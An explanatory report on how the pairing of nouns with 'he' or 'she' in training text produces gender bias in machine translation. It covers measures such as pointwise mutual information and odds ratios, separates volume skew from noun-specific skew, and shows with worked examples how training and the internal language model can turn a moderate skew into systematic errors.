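# How noun and pronoun co-occurrence in training text produces gender bias in machine translation

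## Why a translation system has to choose a gender

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one human language into another. It shows gender bias when its output assigns gender to people in a lopsided pattern regardless of the source text, such as making doctors "he" and nurses "she", or making nearly everybody masculine. Researchers have found this pattern in every generation of the technology. One common explanation is that some nouns in the training text appear far more often near "he" than near "she", while others show the reverse, and a system can learn these pairings and reproduce them where the source gives no reason to. The term "translation system" covers any model that translates text, including general language models, like those behind ChatGPT, when someone asks them for a translation.

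### Where languages put gender

A translation system has to choose a gender because languages differ in which words carry it. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, divides languages into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, express gender only in a few basic word pairs, such as "sister" and "brother". English and Danish have gendered pronouns, but most of their nouns are neutral. Spanish and Arabic have grammatical gender, which means that every noun belongs to a class such as masculine or feminine, and articles, adjectives and some verbs change form to agree with it. For objects, the class is largely arbitrary (the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French). For people, it normally follows the person's gender, so *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for annotating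 gender in translations, considers bias only in words for living beings.

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" ("o" means he or she, "bir" means a) does not indicate whether the doctor is a man or a woman. In Hungarian, "ő egy mérnök" can mean either "he is an engineer" or "she is an engineer". Basque needs no pronoun in "mediku bat da" (word for word, "doctor a is"), and its personal pronouns are gender-neutral. Korean has "kunye" for "she" and "ku" for "he", but speakers who do not want to specify gender can use "kyay", an informal word for someone of their own age or younger. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019) built their test sentences around "kyay" in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*. An English translation of any of these sentences normally opens with "he" or "she", which specifies a gender that the original did not.

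The English noun "doctor" can refer to anyone, whereas Spanish has "el doctor" for a man and "la doctora" for a woman, and German has "der Arzt" and "die Ärztin", with gender marked on both the article and the noun. Other words in a sentence can mark gender too. Turkish "o iyi bir arkadaş" has no gender marks, English "she is a good friend" has one, and Spanish "ella es una buena amiga" has four. Sometimes the noun is neutral and a neighbouring word shows the gender. Italian "insegnante" can be any teacher, but an old teacher is "vecchia insegnante" if a woman and "vecchio insegnante" if a man.

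A translator working into English can avoid choosing a gender by writing "the person is a doctor" or using singular "they". Cho and colleagues regard "the person" as the best rendering of a Korean sentence without context, though they note that translation services seldom produce it. Human translators sometimes have to choose too. Daphne du Maurier never reveals the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, and translators into five languages with grammatical gender had to make the character a man or a woman.

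### Three kinds of source sentence

What counts as a mistake depends on the source, which often states no gender. In February 2025, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues entered the Finnish sentences "Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja" into DeepL and Google Translate for *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (2025). They got "He is a doctor. She is a nurse", although "hän" is the same neutral pronoun both times. Neither English sentence is wrong on its own, since Finnish permits both readings. The bias appears as a skew across many such sentences, and anyone measuring it has to decide what proportions of masculine and feminine translations would be acceptable. Johnson (2020), writing for Google in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, takes a stricter view and counts any gender in the translation that the source leaves unspecified as bias.

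Other source sentences do indicate gender, usually with a pronoun. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, use the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". The doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation should have "la doctora", and "el doctor" changes the meaning. A system has to link "her" to the doctor and not to the nurse to get this right, and people agree on such links about 95% of the time. Recent models still make these errors. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, show two Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. A housekeeper called "he" in the English text became the feminine "la governante", and a farmer called "she" became the masculine "il contadino". The researchers also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in their English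 test sentences to see how a system translates the same noun when the source doesn't indicate gender.

A system may also have to choose a gender when people speak about themselves, as in "I am a student". *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way, 2019) gives the example "I am happy", which in French is "je suis heureux" if the speaker is a man and "je suis heureuse" if the speaker is a woman. The adjective's ending alone can mark the gender, with no "he" or "she" in either language. The correct form depends on the speaker's gender, which the English sentence doesn't indicate. Most systems at the time also translated each sentence in isolation, so they couldn't use clues from earlier sentences.

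### How a translation system learns and produces text

Developers of a dedicated translation system train it on parallel text, a large collection of sentences in one language, each paired with its translation in another. Google Translate learned from hundreds of millions of translated examples from the web, according to *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* by Kuczmarski (2018), a Google product manager.

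Training goes through these sentence pairs many times. The model converts the whole source sentence into a set of numbers, then predicts the translation from left to right. At each position, it gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability based on the source sentence and the preceding part of the translation. The training procedure compares this prediction with the word the human translator wrote and adjusts the model slightly to make that word more probable in the same context.

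Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2026) add that training compares the system's output with only one reference translation, which matters for gender. Suppose the sentence pair is "o bir doktor" and "he is a doctor". Training on this pair makes "he" more probable at the start of the sentence. Because the probabilities must add up to one, this lowers the probability of alternatives, including "she", which would have been just as faithful to the Turkish. The human translator may have known from the rest of the document that this doctor was a man, but that context is lost when the sentence pair is separated from the document.

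When a trained system translates a new sentence, it has no human translation to compare with. It computes the probabilities for the first word, picks one (the most probable word, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the output and repeats the process for the next word. In "he is a doctor", the system chooses the pronoun before the English noun, but it has already processed the Turkish "doktor", so that noun can still influence the pronoun. In Spanish, the article comes before the noun, so after "la", "doctora" is much more probable than "doctor". Vanmassenhove and colleagues write that when the source does not indicate gender, the system chooses the statistically most likely variant, masculine or feminine depending on its training data. Their own data came from the European Parliament, where men had spoken about two thirds of the sentences.

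A general language model also produces its output word by word, but it learns differently. It trains mostly on ordinary text in single languages, learning to predict how a passage continues, and developers then train it further to follow instructions, including requests to translate. Its training text does include some translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports more than 30 million translation pairs in the training text of PaLM, a Google language model whose developers had not included them on purpose. But the share is small. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) examines a multilingual training run that also had no deliberately added parallel text. The share of parallel sentences ranged from 0.24% for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61% for English and Spanish across 36 language pairs.

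Dedicated translation systems and general language models are converging. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's developers took Gemma 3, a general model, fine-tuned it for translation and then trained it again with automatic scores of translation quality as the reward. Starting from a general model widens the possible sources of gender bias. A dedicated system can learn to pair "nurse" with "she" only from its training translations and any other text its developers added, while a general model can learn it from any English page that mentions a nurse, and there are vastly more of those.

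### From a frequent pronoun to particular nouns

The earliest account listed in Savoldi and colleagues' 2021 survey is a 2004 manual analysis of English–German translation by Frank and others, which treated wrong gender agreement as a grammatical shortcoming of the software. The historian of science Londa Schiebinger (2014) brought the problem wider attention. Spanish newspapers had interviewed her in Madrid, and when she ran the articles through Google Translate, the English text repeatedly referred to her as "he". Spanish usually omits the subject pronoun, but English requires one, so the software had to supply it.

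Schiebinger attributed the result to "he" being more common on the web than "she". In American English books, the ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns peaked at 4 to 1 in the 1960s and had since fallen to about 2 to 1. Language-processing experts at a workshop she convened in 2012 told her after about 20 minutes that they could fix the problem. Gendered Innovations' *Machine Translation*, a case study from the project behind that workshop, argues that evening out the pronouns in the training text would not be enough, because systems would then give men and women the wrong gender at random. Software would have to work out the gender of each person in the text.

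Frequency explains a masculine default, the tendency to choose masculine forms whatever the noun. But a system that had learned only that "he" is the more common word would have made the Finnish nurse a man too. In the first large test, in April 2018, Prates, Avelar and Lamb put 1,019 occupations into simple sentences in 12 languages that leave gender open and had Google Translate turn them into English (*Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, 2018). Masculine pronouns dominated, beyond what American employment figures would predict, but some occupations were still translated with "she". That December Google began to offer both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for "o bir doktor", and Kuczmarski acknowledged that its earlier single translations had tended to be masculine for "strong" and "doctor" and feminine for "nurse" and "beautiful".

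Something about the individual word must therefore determine the gender, and the usual candidate is collocation. Two words collocate when they occur near each other more often than you would expect from their separate frequencies. For example, "strong" collocates with "tea" but "powerful" does not, even though "powerful tea" would make sense. A noun can collocate with a pronoun in the same way.

Cho and colleagues write that training on large corpora "may incur an association" between a neutral pronoun in the source and a gendered pronoun in the target, "for lexicon pairs that frequently collocate in the corpora". For example, if the English sentences about nurses in the training text mostly contain "she", the system learns to translate the neutral pronoun "kyay" as "she" when the sentence is about a nurse. This noun-specific skew is close to what they call SBias. They distinguish it from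 the effect Schiebinger described, volume skew, which arises because masculine words are more frequent overall and which they call VBias. The two skews can work in opposite directions, so a service that outputs "she" more often is not necessarily less biased, since its output may only reflect a stronger stereotype about certain jobs.

The wording is cautious ("under some circumstances", "may"), and the evidence available in 2019 justified that caution. Cho and colleagues ran 4,236 Korean sentences through three commercial services and counted the pronouns in the output. In the same year, Stanovsky and colleagues tested translations of 3,888 sentences containing a gender cue into eight languages, and found that systems did better when the cue matched the stereotype of the occupation. Newer systems show a similar pattern. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre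 and Perez, 2026) finds a systematic preference for masculine forms when current services and language models, including GPT-5, translate out of Basque. All these studies test output, but the claim is also about a corpus, and outsiders cannot read the text on which the commercial services trained.

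## Measuring how strongly a noun is tied to "he" or "she" in a corpus

Researchers can count how often a noun such as "nurse" occurs near "he" and near "she" in large public corpora, including Wikipedia, news archives and the translated proceedings of the European Parliament. The balance between the two counts is the noun's pronoun association. Researchers can turn the counts into a score in several ways, and some nouns lean towards men under one score and towards women under another.

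### Counts and shares

In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 English sentences, "he" appears in 200,000 and "she" in 100,000. The nouns "nurse", "engineer" and "cashier" each appear in 1,000 sentences.

| | Sentences with "he" | Sentences with "she" | Share of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 150 | 300 | 67% |
| engineer | 300 | 50 | 14% |
| cashier | 200 | 150 | 43% |
| whole corpus | 200,000 | 100,000 | 33% |

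The simplest measure is the raw co-occurrence count, the number of sentences that contain both the noun and the pronoun. It is easy to misread because it grows with the noun's frequency. If the corpus had ten times as many sentences about cashiers, with the same mix of pronouns, "cashier" would occur with "she" 1,500 times, five times as often as "nurse" does. But a cashier in the text would be no more likely to be a woman than before.

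The share of "she" among gendered pronouns avoids this problem. For "nurse" it is 300 out of 450, or 67%, however often the corpus mentions nurses. Which way a noun leans depends on the baseline. At 43%, "cashier" leans towards men compared with an even split, but towards women compared with the corpus as a whole.

### Pointwise mutual information and the odds ratio

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) makes the comparison with the whole corpus part of the score. Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), proposed it as a way to find associated words automatically, partly to help people who write dictionaries. For two words x and y, the formula is:

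PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x, y) is the probability that both words occur in the same stretch of text, which in the invented corpus is a sentence. P(x) × P(y) is what that probability would be if the words were independent. With a base-2 logarithm, the score is in bits. A score of 0 means that the words co-occur as often as chance predicts, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often. Church and Hanks calculate a score of 6.1 bits for "set" followed by "off", which means that the pair occurs almost 70 times as often as chance predicts.

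"She" occurs in one in ten sentences in the invented corpus, so if it were independent of "nurse", we would expect it in 100 of the 1,000 sentences with "nurse". It occurs in 300, so the PMI is log₂ 3, or 1.585. We would expect "he" in 200 of those sentences, but it occurs in 150, so the PMI is log₂ 0.75, or −0.415.

Determining which way a noun leans takes two PMI scores, one with masculine pronouns and one with feminine pronouns, because a noun for a person can be associated with both. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a PMI of 1.62 between "librarian" and feminine pronouns and 1.50 between "driver" and masculine ones, in a dataset of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. To see how far "librarian" leans towards feminine pronouns, you would also need its score with masculine ones.

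Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, therefore subtract one PMI from the other. This cancels out the noun's own frequency and leaves the logarithm of how many times more likely the noun is to occur near words for one gender than near words for the other. In a 2014 copy of the English Wikipedia, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to occur near feminine words ("she", "woman", "sister" and so on) as near masculine ones. This ratio corresponds to 1.9 bits, close to the 2 bits in the invented "nurse" example.

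The log odds ratio is almost equal to the difference between the two PMI scores, which is exactly −2. Among the sentences with "he", 150 contain "nurse" and 199,850 do not. Among those with "she", 300 do and 99,700 do not. Dividing the odds for "he" by the odds for "she" gives 0.249, whose base-2 logarithm is −2.003. The two measures stay close as long as the noun appears in only a small fraction of the sentences, which is true of any occupation in a large general corpus. The odds ratio has the advantage of a standard formula for its margin of error.

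### Volume skew and noun-specific skew

PMI also makes it possible to separate a noun's own leaning from the greater frequency of "he". The probability of finding "he" in a sentence that contains the noun n is P(he|n) = P(he, n) / P(n). Substituting this into the definition of PMI gives:

PMI(he, n) = log [ P(he|n) / P(he) ]

Rearranged, this becomes log P(he|n) = log P(he) + PMI(he, n). The same holds for "she", and subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

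log [ P(he|n) / P(she|n) ] = log [ P(he) / P(she) ] + [ PMI(he, n) − PMI(she, n) ]

The left side is the noun's total leaning, which is positive if "he" is more common than "she" in the noun's sentences and negative if "she" is more common. The first term on the right is the volume skew, which is the same for every noun in the corpus because it doesn't contain n. The bracketed term is the noun-specific skew. The equation requires no assumptions about language and holds exactly for any corpus in which the counts are above zero.

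In the invented corpus "he" is twice as common as "she", so the volume skew is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

| | Total leaning | Volume skew | Noun-specific skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| engineer | 2.585 | 1 | 1.585 |
| cashier | 0.415 | 1 | −0.585 |

"Cashier" is more strongly tied to "she" than to "he", since it occurs with "she" one and a half times as often as chance predicts and with "he" exactly as often. It still occurs with "he" more often in total, because "he" is the more common pronoun in the corpus. A system that always chose the more frequent pronoun for each noun would use "he" for every cashier, and someone looking only at its output could mistake this for a stereotype about cashiers. If the two pronouns were equally common and each noun's associations stayed the same, the system would use "she" for every cashier. It would use "she" for the nurse and "he" for the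 engineer in both cases.

Cho and colleagues distinguished VBias from SBias in words rather than with this formula. Their numerical index for translations combines both effects in one score.

Noun-specific skew is also a broader idea than SBias, which refers only to social prejudice. A noun can lean towards "she" because most people in the job are women, or because newspapers write mainly about the women who do it. In the 2014 Wikipedia text, Valentini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between an occupation's PMI score and its percentage of women in the United States, so the text follows employment to a considerable extent, but not exactly. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) uses the term "reporting bias" for the general fact that how often something appears in text need not match how often it occurs in the world.

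### The cashier pattern in real corpora

Real corpora contain the cashier pattern too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, counted 5.3 million masculine pronouns and 1.6 million feminine ones in the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large news corpus used to train an early language model called ELMo. They also counted how often each kind of pronoun occurred with occupations stereotyped as male or female. The female-stereotyped occupations occurred with masculine pronouns 81,000 times and with feminine ones only 36,000 times.

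Even the female-stereotyped occupations lean masculine by raw count, but less than the corpus as a whole. Their total leaning is log₂(81/36), or 1.17 bits, and the corpus's volume skew is log₂(5.3/1.6), or 1.73 bits. Their noun-specific skew is therefore −0.56 bits, almost the same as the invented cashier's. The male-stereotyped occupations, with 170,000 masculine and 33,000 feminine co-occurrences, have a noun-specific skew of +0.64 bits.

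Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, repeated the count in the same corpus and three others. Applying the formula to their figures gives these values in bits:

| Corpus | Volume skew | Noun-specific skew, female-stereotyped jobs | Noun-specific skew, male-stereotyped jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word (news) | 1.7 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
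| BooksCorpus (books, largely fiction) | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| WebText (web pages, partial release) | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

In all four corpora, "he" is more common than "she" even alongside female-stereotyped jobs. The volume skew is small in the books, where masculine pronouns are about 1.4 times as frequent as feminine ones, and more than three times as large in the other corpora. The noun-specific skew of the male-stereotyped jobs hardly changes across corpora, but that of the female-stereotyped jobs disappears in Wikipedia. These figures are totals for groups of occupations, so a few very common nouns could account for much of each one.

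The two skews can point in opposite directions in the corpus as a whole. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, examined the roughly 2.1 million instructions and responses used to fine-tune OLMo 3, a language model with public training data. Feminine nouns and pronouns were 7.7% more common than masculine ones, a volume skew of about −0.1 bits. Yet when the researchers used a classifier to label the gender of people in 15 occupations, most of the occupations came out mainly male. Comparing only the overall counts of masculine and feminine words would have missed this.

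### Pronouns that refer to someone else

All these counts, apart from the OLMo classifier labels, treat a pronoun in the same sentence as evidence about the noun, even if the pronoun refers to someone else. In "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", a test sentence that Zhao and colleagues use, "she" refers to the secretary, but a sentence count adds one "she" to the totals for both "secretary" and "developer".

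Simple co-occurrence counts include pronouns that refer to someone other than the noun, and these errors may not cancel out. Nurses often appear in sentences with doctors, and if the doctors in a corpus are mostly men, "nurse" will be counted with many instances of "he" that refer to a doctor. To count only the pronouns that refer to the noun, someone has to link each pronoun to a person, either by hand or with software that makes its own errors. Zhao and colleagues took sentences with such links from OntoNotes, a manually annotated corpus, and obtained about 600 examples, compared with 320,000 co-occurrences from their simple count.

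Strict counting better measures how a corpus portrays nurses, but it is unclear which kind of count better predicts what a translation system will learn. Ordinary training text doesn't mark which person a pronoun refers to, so a misleading pair such as "developer" and "she" may also influence the system. Simple co-occurrence could therefore be the better predictor.

Choosing the window, the stretch of text within which two words count as co-occurring, raises a similar difficulty. Church and Hanks used five words as a compromise, since short windows pick out fixed phrases like "bread and butter" and longer ones pick out looser connections in meaning. Valentini and colleagues used ten words, and Zhao and colleagues used the whole sentence. In "The nurse who had been on duty since six the previous evening said she was tired", the pronoun comes twelve words after the noun, so a ten-word window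 misses it. A whole-sentence window includes it but would miss the pronoun in "The nurse came in. She was tired." Longer windows include more pronouns that refer to the nurse, but also more that refer to someone else.

### Rare nouns and margins of error

PMI is unreliable for rare nouns. If a noun occurs in only four sentences with a pronoun, one extra "she" can change its score substantially. If it never occurs with "she", the formula requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Church and Hanks ignored pairs that occurred together five times or fewer.

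The odds ratio makes it possible to calculate the score's uncertainty. Valentini and colleagues show that, for the PMI difference in natural logarithms, the 95% confidence interval is approximately the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the noun's co-occurrence counts with the two genders. For the invented cashier, with counts of 200 and 150, the noun-specific skew of −0.585 bits has an interval from about −0.89 to −0.28 bits. This excludes zero, so the skew towards women is unlikely to be due to sampling chance. In a corpus a tenth of the size, with counts of 20 and 15, the score would be the same but the interval would be about −1.55 to 0.38 bits, so the noun might have no skew.

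The formula treats each co-occurrence as a separate piece of evidence. But one long article about a male nurse can contribute dozens of uses of "he", so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives. In a very large corpus, even a tiny leaning toward one pronoun will be statistically significant, so the size of the score is more informative than the result of the test.

### PMI compared with word embeddings

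Much of the research on gender in text uses word embeddings instead of PMI. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often 300. A training program adjusts these numbers until words from similar contexts have similar lists. To score a noun, researchers calculate its average similarity to a set of feminine words and subtract its average similarity to a set of masculine words.

Embeddings can detect indirect associations. Two words that never appear together can still have similar lists of numbers because they appear near the same other words, so an embedding may connect a rare job title with women through its more common synonyms. PMI uses only direct co-occurrence and would miss this connection. In tests, the methods' scores match the proportion of women in occupations about equally well. Valentini and colleagues report correlations of 0.71 for two kinds of embedding, Skip-gram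 and GloVe, and 0.69 for PMI.

The drawback of embeddings is that their scores also depend on how common a word is. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with five shuffled copies of the English Wikipedia, each made by moving all of its roughly 1.7 billion words to random positions. Every word kept its frequency but lost its original neighbours, so no noun had a real association with either gender. A good measure should give scores close to zero on such text.

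With both Skip-gram and GloVe embeddings, common words leaned towards men, and the leaning grew with frequency. With GloVe, rare words leaned towards women. PMI scores showed no clear dependence on frequency, although they leaned slightly towards men throughout. The researchers attribute the distortion in the embedding scores to the unequal frequencies of the gendered words, combined with the tendency of embeddings to encode how common a word is as well as what it means. In this Wikipedia text, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

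Comparing the embedding scores of a common noun such as "doctor" and a rare one such as "phlebotomist" could show a gender difference caused by frequency alone. An embedding score can mix volume skew with noun-specific skew, and the two are then hard to separate. PMI also allows a more powerful significance test. The usual test for embeddings repeatedly reassigns the gendered words to two random groups and checks how often the score is as large as the original. With only eight words in each group, it has little power. In the 2021 comparison, just two occupations had a significant leaning under this test, whereas most did under the odds-ratio test used with PMI.

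### Do writers mention gender because it is surprising?

A more basic objection to reading a stereotype from co-occurrence is that people tend to mention what is unusual. They call a blue banana "the blue banana" but a yellow one just "the banana". If they treat gender the same way, they will write "female carpenter" more readily than "male carpenter", and a corpus will overrepresent female carpenters. Counts would then understate the stereotype, or even reverse it.

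Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, tested this idea on 119 billion words from Reddit and 3 billion from Wikipedia. They counted how often adjectives such as "male" or "female" modified each of 37 occupation nouns, then compared the results with US labour statistics. If people mentioned gender because it was surprising, the adjectives should have been most frequent for the occupations with the most lopsided workforces. They found almost no correlation (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia).

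On Reddit, writers mentioned gender more often for jobs with a higher proportion of women, with a correlation of about 0.5. This applied to "male nurse" as well as "female nurse". The researchers suggest that people think of women as having a gender and of men as the norm, so jobs done mostly by women bring gender to mind. In a small sample of Reddit threads, offensive language was more common in discussions of jobs associated with women, which may be another reason. The pattern was weak on Wikipedia, perhaps because its style rules discourage unnecessary adjectives.

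The study is only indirectly relevant to pronoun association because it counted adjectives, and a writer who uses "she" is usually just following English grammar, not commenting on someone's gender. If the same pattern did extend to pronouns, "nurse" would appear more often with both "he" and "she", and both PMI scores would be too high. But if both co-occurrence counts increased by the same factor, the difference between the scores would stay the same. This is another reason to rely on the difference rather than either score alone.

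### When the noun itself has two forms

Pronoun association is less informative in German, where the noun itself usually shows the gender. "Ärztin" occurs with the pronoun "sie" (she) because it means a female doctor, and a high PMI between the two words reflects grammar and meaning, not a stereotype. The interesting comparison in German is between the nouns themselves, that is, how much more often "Arzt" appears than "Ärztin". This is the form imbalance, and it needs no pronoun and no window:

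form imbalance = log₂ [ frequency of the masculine form / frequency of the feminine form ]

Pronoun association matters for translation from Turkish into English, while form imbalance matters for translation from English into German. In German, "Arzt" may be more probable than "Ärztin" simply because it is more common. A noun can have a large form imbalance in one language and no pronoun association in another.

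Some nouns, like Italian "insegnante", have the same masculine and feminine form, so you would have to look at the articles and adjectives around them to tell their gender. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) leaves such nouns out of its list of 100 Spanish and 100 French occupation pairs, such as "profesor" and "profesora", because they offer no contrast to observe.

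Form imbalance in Spanish also includes the effect of a convention that English nouns lack, which is the traditional use of the masculine plural for mixed groups. "Doctores" can therefore mean male doctors or doctors in general, and a count of word forms records both uses as masculine. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, deliberately count them this way, on the grounds that the convention makes women less visible. Their figures therefore measure masculine and feminine word forms, not the number of men and women mentioned.

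In one study, GPT-4 Turbo identified the Spanish nouns and pronouns that refer to people in samples from four collections of Spanish–English translations. Masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by about 4 to 1 in the proceedings of the European Parliament and by 5 or 6 to 1 in news. In the English halves of the same sentence pairs, the ratio ranged from nearly even in web text to more than 3 to 1 in news. The comparison between the languages is rough, because the English figures came from a fixed list of words such as "he", "woman" and "boys", and some rest on very few examples (16 masculine and 15 feminine words in one sample of web text).

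These ratios pool all words for people, so they don't measure the imbalance of any one noun, but they can serve as a baseline, just as the overall ratio of "he" to "she" does for pronouns. If masculine forms are four times as common overall, the baseline is 2 bits. A Spanish noun whose masculine form is three times as common as its feminine form has an imbalance of 1.585 bits, so, like "cashier" in English, it leans slightly towards women compared with the rest of the corpus.

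### What multilingual translation data contain

*The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) is the widest survey of gendered words in translation data, covering 55 languages. Native speakers translated a list of about 30 English nouns for people and family members, such as "man", "mother" and "person", and software counts how often the words on each language's list occur. It leaves out pronouns and occupations, so in "my mother was a nurse" it counts "mother" as feminine and ignores "nurse".

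The researchers applied it to FLORES and NTREX, two sets of sentences that professionals translated from English for testing translation systems, and to a sample of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use for training. The table gives the number of gendered nouns per 10,000 words.

| Text | English, feminine | English, masculine | Average of all languages, feminine | Average of all languages, masculine |
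|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES (Wikipedia-based) | 12.1 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| NTREX (news) | 16.6 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 22.4 |
| Common Crawl (web) | 12.0 | 11.5 | 21.2 | 26.0 |

On average, masculine nouns are between 12% and 24% more common in all three. This gap is much smaller than the one between "he" and "she" in most of the English corpora above. In English, the counts are nearly even in Common Crawl and lean towards women in FLORES, although the FLORES count includes only 28 feminine and 15 masculine words. Family nouns come in pairs, and texts that mention fathers often mention mothers too, so a corpus can have even counts of these nouns and still have very uneven counts of the pronouns.

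Muller and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers across languages, because the word lists differ and so does the number of words each language needs for a sentence. Some matches are also mistakes. Vietnamese "ba" means both "father" and "three", so the software counts every "three" as a man. Spanish "padres" can mean "fathers" or "parents".

Individual sentence pairs are more revealing, because they show where a translator added a gender. One English headline in NTREX is about a shark that injured a "13-year-old", without giving the child's gender. The Spanish and Catalan translations use "niño" and "nen", which both mean "boy". Developers score their systems against such translations, and a system that left the child's gender open would match these less closely than one that also wrote "boy".

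## How a skewed association becomes a systematic error

In the invented corpus, 57% of the gendered pronouns that occur with "cashier" are "he". A system that reproduced this share would write "she" for 43% of cashiers, but real systems often give a noun the same gender nearly every time. Training turns the frequencies in the corpus into probabilities, the source sentence raises or lowers these probabilities, and a decoding procedure uses them to choose words. A moderate skew can grow at each step.

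### What training rewards

Training scores each prediction by its cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word in the human translation. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 and "she" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 0.11 when the translator wrote "he" and 2.30 when the translator wrote "she".

Suppose that translators wrote "he" for 57% of cashiers and "she" for the rest, and that nothing in the source sentences indicates which. If the model gives "he" the probability q and "she" the probability 1 − q, its average loss is:

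loss(q) = −[0.57 × ln q + 0.43 × ln(1 − q)]

The expected loss is 0.69 for an even split, 0.68 when q matches the corpus share of 0.57, and 1.05 when q = 0.9. The loss is lowest when q equals the corpus share, so training penalises a model for ignoring the skew and penalises it much more for exaggerating the skew to 0.9. In theory, a model with enough examples should match the corpus share.

The loss does not measure how the model arrived at its prediction. If translators wrote "he" for 95% of mechanics, a model can correctly predict nearly all of those pronouns from the word "mechanic" alone, even if every source sentence states the person's gender.

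### The internal language model

Most dedicated translation systems have an encoder, which converts the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which predicts the translation from those numbers. The decoder can often predict the next word just from the words it has already produced. After "The mechanic has finished", for example, "his" is likely whatever the source sentence was. During training, the decoder therefore acquires an internal language model, which predicts words in the target language without using the source.

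In principle, you could calculate a system's internal language model by averaging its predictions over every possible source sentence. This is infeasible, so *Improving Language Model Integration for Neural Machine Translation* (Herold, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compares several approximations. The simplest replaces the encoder's output with zeros, and another trains a separate language model on only the target side of the parallel text.

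Their experiments also show that the internal language model affects translations. They combined an English–German system with an external language model trained on news, which raised its BLEU score from 28.9 to 30.0. (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.) The score rose to 31.7 when they also cancelled out part of the internal language model's influence. The internal model had learned its word probabilities from scientific talks, and these had been interfering with the better-suited probabilities learned from news.

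In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used the zeros method to study gender in systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. In Italian, for example, "I have become a student" needs a masculine or feminine verb form ("diventato" or "diventata"). For the words they studied, the masculine form had an average share of 68% to 71% in the training data, depending on the language. Their main system's internal language model gave it 74% to 81%.

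The speaker's voice often outweighed this expectation. The masculine "diventato" had a 57% share in the training data and an 85% share in the internal language model, yet for one recording the full system gave the feminine "diventata" a probability of 99%. A second type of system had a weaker masculine expectation, 63% to 64%, but its output followed that expectation more closely. It got only 39% to 50% of the feminine words right, compared with 77% to 81% for the main system. Error rates therefore depend on both how skewed a system's expectations are and how well it uses the source.

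Conti and colleagues conclude that the systems learned that masculine forms are more common overall, and did not simply copy the skew of each word. They point out that 88% of the feminine forms in the main system's Spanish output were rarer in the training data than their masculine counterparts. This is weak evidence against noun-specific skew, because a system that recognises a woman's voice should choose the feminine form even when it is rarer. A better test would use sentences without any gender cue.

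### A simplified model of prior and cue

A small calculation shows how expectations and source combine. It is a simplification with invented numbers, since a real network has no separate step in which it multiplies two odds:

output odds = prior odds × strength of the gender cue

The prior odds are the odds of the masculine form before the system accounts for a gender cue in the source sentence. Suppose they are 20 to 1 for "mechanic", and the cue, the pronoun "she", favours the feminine by 8 to 1. The output odds are then 20/8, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of the masculine. The system has used the cue, which cut the odds to an eighth, but the masculine form is still more probable.

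The table gives the probability of the masculine form for three nouns, assuming that "he" is as strong a cue as "she". The prior odds are 4 to 3 for "cashier" and 1 to 2 for "nurse", as in the invented corpus.

| | No cue | "she" in the source | "he" in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| mechanic | 95% | 71% | 99% |
| cashier | 57% | 14% | 91% |
| nurse | 33% | 6% | 80% |

The more probable form is wrong only for the female mechanic. The cue is equally strong for every noun, but only the mechanic's prior is strong enough to outweigh it. A second, independent cue of the same strength would correct the error, because the two cues together would favor the feminine form by a factor of 64 (8 × 8), while the prior favors the masculine form by a factor of 20.

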